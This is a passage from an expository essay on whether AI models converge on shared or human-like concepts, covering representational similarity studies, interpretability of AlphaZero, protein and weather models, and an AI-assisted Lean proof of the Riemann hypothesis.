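The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, for a score of 0.7. Multiplying all of one model's numbers by ten would leave the score unchanged. With n items and k neighbours each, the general formula is

score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the set of item i's nearest neighbours in model A. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average. That is 0.5 here, so 0.7 is less impressive than it looks.

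### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues used this score to argue that networks trained in different ways, on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are pictures and sentences, and more capable models supposedly come closer to representing the reality behind them.

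Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a range of visual tasks arranged photographs in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

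The highest score was about 0.16, which means that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Chance would give about 0.01 with ten neighbours per item, so the agreement was real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some training methods teach a network to distinguish things that occur together from things paired at random. Such a network does best if the similarity it gives to a and b is, up to a constant,

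log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This is the logarithm of how many times more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of scenes, and occur together in 0.5%, the ratio is 0.005 / 0.0001 = 50. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, these ratios would be the same for pictures and text, and both networks would learn the same similarities.

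Colours give some support to this. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs and another from language models, and both roughly matched the arrangement people perceive. But most pictures could have many captions, and no picture shows "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from the paper's reviewers. If the argument is right, agreement should be lower when captions leave a lot out, and more detailed captions did raise the agreement scores.

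### Scores that grow with the models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. The work came from Maria Brbić's laboratory at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Brbić recalls that they started by asking why a measure should find any similarity between two random models that had never seen data.

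More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, and both differences would raise their similarity scores even if the models had learned nothing in common. Width matters because of how centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the models' complete tables of similarities between items. It gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of coordinates divided by the number of test items. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

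To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own, and recalculated the best match each time. They took the score τ that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded, and rescaled the real score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Anything below τ counts as zero. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

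Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs they represent as close together. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in reference to the earlier Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

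*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tests a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, this measure joins all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links that two models share. In the five-item example, the vision model's links are wolf–dog, dog–cat, cat–bus and bus–car, and the language model's are wolf–cat, cat–dog, dog–car and car–bus. The models share two of their four links, dog–cat and bus–car.

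On the same 204 pairs, this score also remained after correction and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave shared links less weight when the models disagreed about their length. Under a rule that cut a link's weight by about three-fifths for a 10% disagreement, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. The trend with model size also flattened as they made the rule stricter. Larger models therefore agree more on which things belong together, even across the whole collection, but agreement on how far apart things are is much weaker. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) generalises the point and defines what two models share by the set of criteria on which they match.

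### Fifteen million neighbours

With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested the models on much larger collections, where both could make sensible choices that didn't match. Given a photograph of a car, for example, a vision model could find another car in the same pose, while a language model could find a caption about the same make of car.

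Measured by each item's ten nearest neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million, still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. But pairs of models of the same kind scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't explain the whole fall. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood to 1% of all items, so that it grew with the collection, agreement between pictures and text was stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

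Missing information in the captions explains only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs, and compared how the models ranked the distances between all the items. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, at only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. But within single categories it reached 77–85% of that level, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with the conclusion that only coarse structure is shared.

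They also found that, among 55 language models, the recent ones that did best on tests of knowledge and reasoning were no longer getting closer to vision models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Across 21 language models, they found that the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 with those captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Ability at mathematical problems showed no significant correlation with agreement.

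With good captions, the best scores passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The best scores were also higher than the score for CLIP, which is explicitly trained to match pictures with captions. But Herbst and colleagues used only 1,024 items at a time, so their results concern the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues also found.

### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

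Different descriptions of a molecule can contain nearly the same information, whereas a caption leaves out most of a picture. Chemists can write ethanol as the string CCO or list the positions of its atoms. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models whose inputs included strings, atomic positions, protein sequences and protein structures.

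Models given small molecules as strings and models given atomic positions arranged the molecules in similar ways. They agreed less than models with the same kind of input did, but more than the best scores for vision and language models. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures agreed almost twice as strongly as the best of these small-molecule pairs. The better a materials model predicted energy, the closer its representation was to that of the most accurate model.

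One exception was MACE-OFF, a model trained on small molecules, which predicted their energies well but represented them quite differently from the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that its representation suits a narrow range of chemistry, since another of the strong models did much better on a more varied test. This fits the idea that a greater variety of tasks narrows the choice of concepts, but it also shows that a model can be accurate on one kind of problem without using the common representation.

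Models can also agree when they represent their inputs poorly. The researchers gave models trained mainly on materials a set of molecules, many of them large, that were very different from their training data. The models predicted energies badly, yet nearly all of them represented the molecules with the same limited information. Agreement is therefore evidence of shared knowledge only if the models also predict well.

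On familiar materials, models trained on the same data resembled each other more than models with the same design did, but on the unfamiliar molecules the reverse was true. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret the convergence among accurate models as a sign of "a common underlying representation of physical reality", but say that models do not yet encode truly universal structure.

### Do people arrange things the same way?

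To compare models with people, researchers need to know how people group objects. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a method in which people see three objects and choose the odd one out. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but if the third object is wine, milk may go with the wine because both are drinks. Millions of these choices about 1,854 objects show which ones people consider similar. People often disagree, so even a perfect predictor of the typical answer would be right only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

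In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used the distances between pictures inside vision models to choose the odd one out, and compared the choices with people's. A model's accuracy at classifying photographs barely predicted how often it agreed with people, with a correlation of about 0.1. The model's size and design had essentially no effect. The training data and training goal mattered much more, and models trained on pictures with text, or on larger and more varied sets of pictures, agreed with people more often. The models captured human concepts of food and animals well, but not of sports or royalty.

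A learned linear transformation, which stretches some directions and shrinks others, brought the models substantially closer to people, even on objects not used to fit it. The models therefore already contained much of the information people use, but weighted it differently.

Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the same kind of question to ChatGPT-3.5 and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts pictures. From 4.7 million choices, they derived 66 dimensions for each group, most of which people could interpret, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The models' dimensions closely matched both those derived from human choices and activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises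 these results.

This is good evidence that the models can sort objects as people do, but weaker evidence about their internal concepts, because the dimensions come from the models' answers. The method also describes each object with a few positive quantities, which tends to make the dimensions readable whether people or models gave the answers.

Language models match people less well where concepts depend on the senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people's ratings well on properties such as emotion, but less well on how a thing looks or feels, or how people move when they use it. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), linked GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 to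 its additional training on images. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that concepts extracted from language models predicted human odd-one-out choices, but fell short of the human ceiling and diverged from human concepts on visual dimensions.

### More accurate but less like us

According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), larger models should fit brain recordings better if machines and brains are converging on the same representation. Vision models once followed this pattern. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) examined how well networks predict the responses of neurons in a part of the monkey brain that helps recognise objects. The fit improved with accuracy until networks correctly labelled about 70% of a standard set of photographs, when the best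 one explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that, more accurate networks fitted worse. EVA-02, which surpassed people on one version of the labelling test, fitted the neurons no better than a network from 2019.

The networks may have started to use different evidence. Linsley and colleagues had people mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, then calculated which parts most affected each network's answer. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, more accurate networks disagreed more with people about which parts mattered, often relying on backgrounds or even watermarks. This resembles the falling part of the curve that Hubinger attributed to Olah, but the study measured how human-like the networks are rather than how well people can understand them. A person may understand that a network is using a watermark even though people would not use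 it themselves.

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), by contrast, used 86 representations to predict the choices people made while learning from pictures, and found that larger models tended to predict them better. Results on these tasks had a strong negative correlation with those from the marked pictures. A network can evidently come to group objects more as people do while relying less on the pixels people use to recognise them.

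Researchers can also train networks to be more human-like. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), networks with different designs, training data and goals matched human judgements about equally well after extra training on human-like similarities. Linsley's team improved networks' fit to the neurons by training them to use the parts of pictures that people had marked. These networks can therefore learn human-like arrangements, but training for accuracy alone doesn't reliably produce them.

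### Do individual features recur?

Similarity scores do not identify particular concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that these scores cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity appears for horses and also for cows on dark nights, it could mean "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow". We could not determine which by finding the same pattern in a second network.

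Sparse autoencoders split a model's activity into separate features, so researchers can check whether the same features recur in different models. Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, paired features from different models that were active on the same text and found that they were arranged in similar ways. But the tool is not very consistent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeatedly trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of one language model, changing only the random starting numbers. Only about 30% of the roughly 131,000 features recurred across runs.

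The language model was the same each time, so a list of features can't be a complete inventory of its concepts. It is also hard to measure whether larger models are less legible, because the share of features that people can label depends on the autoencoder's size, settings and random start as well as on the model. A fair comparison would need several autoencoders for each of a series of models, and people who label randomly chosen features without knowing which model each came from.

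### Agreement through shared data

Models may agree with each other and with us because of what people choose to photograph and write about. A picture and its caption usually share a subject, because the photographer probably pointed the camera at the thing the caption names.

Shared design may contribute too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights before training, compared with 0.612 after training. According to the paper, the models start out alike because of their common design, and training drives them apart. But even untrained models receive the same text, so the higher score may also reflect the input. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three language models of one general design had higher CKA with each other than with a model of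 another design, although the nearest-neighbour score did not separate the two designs. It considers shared training-data statistics a better explanation than a universal abstraction for most of the models, but leaves the question open.

The models' design alone can't explain the agreement that remained after the EPFL correction. Shuffling the captions doesn't change either model, so any similarity due only to their design would persist after the shuffle and count towards τ. The remaining agreement must come from something a picture and its own caption share. This could be the scene itself or the describer's choice of what to mention, and the scores can't be used to separate the two.

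Some evidence doesn't depend on captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compared networks that predict how the same environment will change. For several pairs of good models, a simple mapping between their representations preserved their ability to plan. The models of materials are a better test, because many were trained on different datasets and none needed a person to describe a crystal in words. But people chose which materials to include, and the energies those models learn to predict come from density functional theory, an approximation physicists use because exact quantum calculations are too slow. Some of the models' agreement could come from learning the same errors.

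## Reading concepts out of systems that outperform people

Language models learn from human text, and models of materials learn from calculations that physicists designed, so any human concepts in them may have come from the data. But DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became much stronger than any person. Any human chess concepts it uses must therefore have come from the game itself. Researchers can also test whether the best human players can learn concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

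### AlphaZero and the concepts of human chess

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The search explores possible continuations, using the network at every step. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined the network without the search.

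The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates positions with formulas people wrote. These formulas score features such as material (the total value of each side's pieces), mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and the safety of the king. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. They trained linear probes for each concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

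For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw position and on the untrained network, so training must have made the concepts easier to read. Accuracy usually stayed low for the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that the probes eventually predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75.

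The researchers also fitted a formula that predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result from a few human concepts. Material was the best predictor early in training, and mobility and king safety became important later. When the formula used only the numbers of pieces, the best-fitting values ended up close to those in beginners' books, where a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight or bishop three. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he saw these results. He also thought AlphaZero first learned what the pieces are worth and then how to judge attacks on the king.

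This is strong evidence that a system trained without human games learned concepts that match human ones, although probes can't show that the network uses those concepts. The probed positions came from human games, so the results may not hold for positions that people rarely reach.

### A different route through the openings

AlphaZero's first moves as White became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, where H bits is the variety of an even choice among 2ᴴ moves. The untrained network chose almost evenly among White's 20 possible first moves, which gives 4.32 bits. The trained network averaged 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, the figure was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by moving the king's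 pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century it was 1.87 bits, equivalent to an even choice among between three and four moves.

Part of this difference arises because AlphaZero's record includes its first random games, whereas the human record mostly covers relatively expert players. AlphaZero's training also included random moves to encourage exploration.

Separately trained copies of AlphaZero sometimes learned to play different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main third moves, which many players now consider equally good. Of four copies, two gave one of these moves a probability of at least 85%, and two gave the other at least 85%. The probes, however, gave very similar results on a second training run. The copies therefore seem to have converged on the concepts they use to judge positions, while their choice between equally good moves was a matter of chance.

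### What the probes missed

Several concepts about pawns were hard to read from AlphaZero's network, perhaps because the probes could use only a few of its activations and a board usually has many pawns. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read early in training, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. Some other concepts were easiest to read in an early layer and harder to read in later ones. The network may have used them for an intermediate calculation and then discarded them, or stored them in a form that a linear probe misses.

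Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another strong chess network. Their tests for ideas such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% accurate in deeper ones. They describe this drop as a drift towards "alien representations", but it shows only that the human concepts have become harder to read, not that unfamiliar concepts have replaced them.

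Sometimes a mismatch between a network and a human formula has a simple explanation that any chess player can understand. McGrath's team looked at the positions where the probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for such captures because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for them.

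Much of the network remains unexplained. Most probes stopped improving about halfway through its 20 main layers, so the later layers must be choosing moves or calculating things not on the researchers' list. The team also split the network's activity into components without using human labels, but could not explain most of those in the later layers.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts and teach them to people. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity that helps explain a plan.

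They began with positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves, because the choice there probably depends on something learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ its activity after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for a direction v that involves few of the network's numbers and satisfies

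v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step. In other words, the activity lies at least as far along v in the chosen line as in the rejected one. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way.

Many of these directions are familiar or apply to only one position, so the researchers used two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers collected more positions that fitted the direction and chose a student, an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the student on some of these positions, and its moves in the rest improved more than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This short training produced a gain that had originally taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate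 directions.

The second filter tested whether each concept was new to people. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions in the activity each set produced. In one late layer there were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. They then rebuilt each candidate from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's set always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 in every 1,000 survived both filters.

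"New" has a rather weak meaning here. A surviving direction is easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, but it may still be present in human chess. Grandmasters might know an idea well but seldom get the chance to play it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested 13 of the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The players received no labels or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

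| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept was statistically significant. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls gives a borderline result, because eight or more rises in ten changes would happen by luck about 5% of the time.

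The study had no human control group. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might have improved just as much, because they too would have learned to expect surprising moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but point out that players at this level routinely look for such moves anyway. They made this comparison only when they taught the weaker network, and they call the human result a proof of concept.

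The first filter removed any concept that the student network could not pick up from examples, so we can't tell from the experiment what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The 97.6% figure isn't an estimate of the unteachable share either, because many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar or too specific to be useful.

It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could drive it away, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so a few moves later White could sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, and still have the better position. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn close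 to its own king, which players normally avoid.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using immediate threats for long-term aims, but concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied it still improved from none of four correct to two of four. Nobody has stated the concept precisely and briefly, so it counts as alien for now, but people may still be able to understand part of it. Much human expertise is also hard to put into words. An experienced doctor, for example, may recognise an illness from past cases without being able to list the signs.

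The plans were also built from familiar ideas. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in how it combines known ideas and when it applies them, for example by giving less weight to material. If they are right, much of what looks strange in its play may be an unusual use of concepts we already have.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go is a much larger test of whether people can learn from a superhuman system. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol. Professional players have since spent years studying with similar programs.

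Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used one such program, KataGo, to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's choice. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs the next year.

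In a separate analysis of 749,190 moves, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also found an improvement, which was greatest early in the game and among younger players. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises this research and puts the eventual gain at about two percentage points. It also describes a natural experiment. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and, unlike their peers, did not improve significantly, so the programs probably caused much of the improvement.

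Shin and colleagues found several signs that this improvement did not come only from memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves also improved. Players replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's recommended sequence, where a memorised continuation would have been little help. Their play from move 21 to move 50 improved too, although 99% of games had left all previously recorded sequences by move 21.

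They also began to try new moves earlier in the game and became much better at judging them. Before 2016, the first move that departed from all earlier recorded games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' scale. Afterwards, it was only about 0.09 points worse.

This is good evidence that the players weren't copying whole sequences, but it doesn't show exactly what they understood. They may have learned general principles, or a large stock of small patterns that apply in many positions. KataGo is also the kind of program they study with, so a player who had absorbed its preferences would score well even if they couldn't explain them.

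People may also have been moving toward the machines' style of play before they could study it. *Hybrid social learning* describes an analysis of 300 years of Go games, in which human moves increasingly matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Matches became much more common once such programs became public in 2017, but copying can't explain the earlier trend. Stronger human play and stronger machine play seem to have already had some moves in common.

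The remaining gap is still very large. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has exceeded a rating of 3,900 on the Elo scale, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The scale converts a difference in ratings into an expected score, which for a player rated 3,900 would be

1 / (1 + 10^((5185 − 3900)/400)) ≈ 0.0006

or one win in about 1,600 games. But this gap is not purely one of concepts, because the program also examines far more positions than any person can.

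### Features in models of proteins and DNA

A grandmaster can say whether a chess plan makes sense, but nobody has comparable intuition about proteins, which are long chains of units called amino acids. Researchers therefore compare the features inside protein models with databases of known biology. One widely studied model, ESM-2, was trained to fill in missing amino acids. Although its training data contained only sequences, its internal activity also contains information about the proteins' shapes and functions.

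*InterPLM* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders for a small version of ESM-2, which represents each amino acid with 320 numbers. The autoencoders convert these numbers into 10,240 features for each layer. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), this work identified thousands of features that correspond to known biology, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules.

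*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested features from two versions of ESM-2 against 476 known concepts. The smaller version has 8 million adjustable numbers and the larger has 3 billion. The researchers scored each match with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of a feature's activity that falls on examples of the concept, and R is the share of examples that the feature detects. They counted any score above 0.5 as a match.

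Features from the smaller model matched between 15% and 20% of the concepts, and features from the larger one matched 49%, so the tool found more human concepts in the more capable model. This fits the rising part of the curve that Hubinger attributed to Olah, with no sign yet of a fall.

The proportion of features with a match is much smaller. The best sparse autoencoder for the larger model had 20,480 features and produced 2,677 matching pairs of a feature and a concept. Even if every pair involved a different feature, about 87% of the features matched none of the 476 concepts. Some matches may also be loose, because a feature that detected every example of a concept but had 65% of its activity elsewhere would score 0.52 and pass.

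Unmatched features don't necessarily represent unknown biology. Some may be artefacts of the sparse autoencoder, which can produce different features each time it is trained. Others may represent ordinary properties that the database doesn't list. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) therefore looks for features that correspond to the local shape of the chain. The number of features to check is growing quickly. A published set for ESMC, a newer model, has 16,384 features, with their activity already calculated for 6.8 billion proteins.

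The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the tree of life, also applied the method to DNA, working with the company Goodfire. In 2025 they reported features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. Biologists could recognise these matching concepts because they already had names for them.

To make a discovery from an unmatched feature, researchers would need to use it to predict something they can check independently, such as where a protein binds to a drug. The dark matter formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted from a network passed this kind of test when it worked on halos left out of the fitting. But they designed that network so its parts would be easy to turn into formulas, and large protein and genome models are not built that way.

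### Features in weather models

GraphCast forecasts the weather by predicting the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. Systems like it match or exceed strong conventional forecasts with a fraction of the computation, according to *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026).

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders can extract interpretable physical features from GraphCast. Every point in the network's internal grid corresponds to a place on Earth, so researchers can plot a feature on a map and compare it with the weather.

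*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) uses the same approach to look for properties of tropical cyclones. GraphCast represents the atmosphere with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points. The sparse autoencoder converts each set of 512 numbers into 4,096 features, of which only 32 are active at a time. The researchers compare these features with separately measured physical quantities.

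A match with a human concept is less surprising here than in chess. GraphCast receives quantities such as wind and pressure as input, so a feature that tracks a storm may partly repeat that input.

*Beyond Linear Superposition* also warns that ordinary sparse autoencoders can combine several physical mechanisms in one feature, because they process every feature in the same simple way. The paper's alternative gives each feature its own adjustable curve. When the researchers applied it to another weather model, 95.2% of the features were active at least some of the time, though a feature can be active without being understandable to people.

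### How much remains unread

A good club player knows most of the concepts that researchers have identified in AlphaZero. These concepts probably explain much of why its network plays sensible chess, but little of why the full program beats world champions. Search accounts for part of that advantage, and the concepts taught to the grandmasters may account for a little more. Nobody has measured how much depends on concepts that researchers haven't yet identified.

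To test how much of a system's skill depends on features that people can explain, researchers could rebuild the network's activity from only those features and measure how much worse the system performs. A similar test was used on the networks that learned modular addition. This would be better than counting features, because some matter far more than others. A feature that tracks material may influence almost every move, while hundreds of others rarely change one. If the rebuilt AlphaZero still played at grandmaster level but no longer beat grandmasters, its advantage would lie mainly in the part of its activity that people can't yet explain.

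## Machine-made proofs and designs that people struggle to follow

Researchers can also study what a system produces instead of its internal workings. In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures in ways that almost nobody could follow, and for thirty years automated searches have produced circuits and instruments that engineers describe as alien. Difficulty alone doesn't show that the machines used alien concepts, because people also struggle with things that contain no unfamiliar concepts, such as a badly drafted tax code.

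### Long or unfamiliar

A proof can be hard to follow because it is long or because it uses concepts the reader doesn't know. Someone could prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by writing out all 99 additions. That proof would be tedious to read, but anyone who can add could check it. A reader who has never learned about imaginary numbers can't follow even a three-line proof that uses them.

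Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof can use the word "group" while adding almost nothing to its length, because the library already defines it. One can then shorten a long proof by using the library better, or by finding a recurring pattern, defining it once and naming it. If a 200-line argument occurs 500 times, naming it and citing it in one line each time reduces 100,000 lines to about 700.

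If a proof becomes short when someone rewrites it in existing terms, it was merely long. If it becomes short only after someone adds a new definition, it relied on an unnamed concept that its length obscured. If neither shortens it, then either it relies on a concept people have not yet grasped or the theorem has no short proof. Finding out which of these is true can take a long time. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored him. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages 25 years later.

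### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One way to measure this is to add up log p for every whole number up to x that is a power of a single prime p. Up to 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 each contribute log 2, the numbers 3 and 9 each contribute log 3, and 5 and 7 contribute log 5 and log 7, for a total of 7.83. Up to 100, the total is 94.05. The total always stays fairly close to x, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the gap never growing much faster than √x. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. In this form, the claim is that the function's important zeros, the points where it equals zero, all lie on one line in the plane of complex numbers.

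On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis to primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and so on. He published no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released 175,187 files of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The files contain about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. Volunteers ran several independently written checkers on them, and the next day the groups that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof.

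The checkers establish that the theorem is true but not why. Three days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from end to end. Alpöge outlined it in a four-page note, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the outline made no sense to experts in the field. One of them wrote that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

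Alpöge wrote in his note that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted padding it because he finds big numbers funny. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he thought most of those were probably unnecessary too.

### What the proof is made of

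Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into three stages. The first and hardest stage takes a combination of gaps like the one between the running total and x, and shows that the combination can't rise much above √x anywhere in certain long ranges, for example between 10,000 and 1,000,000. The second stage shows that a zero to the right of the line would eventually push the combination above that limit, so no such zero exists. The last stage rules out zeros to the left of the line, because a known symmetry would give any such zero a mirror image on the right.

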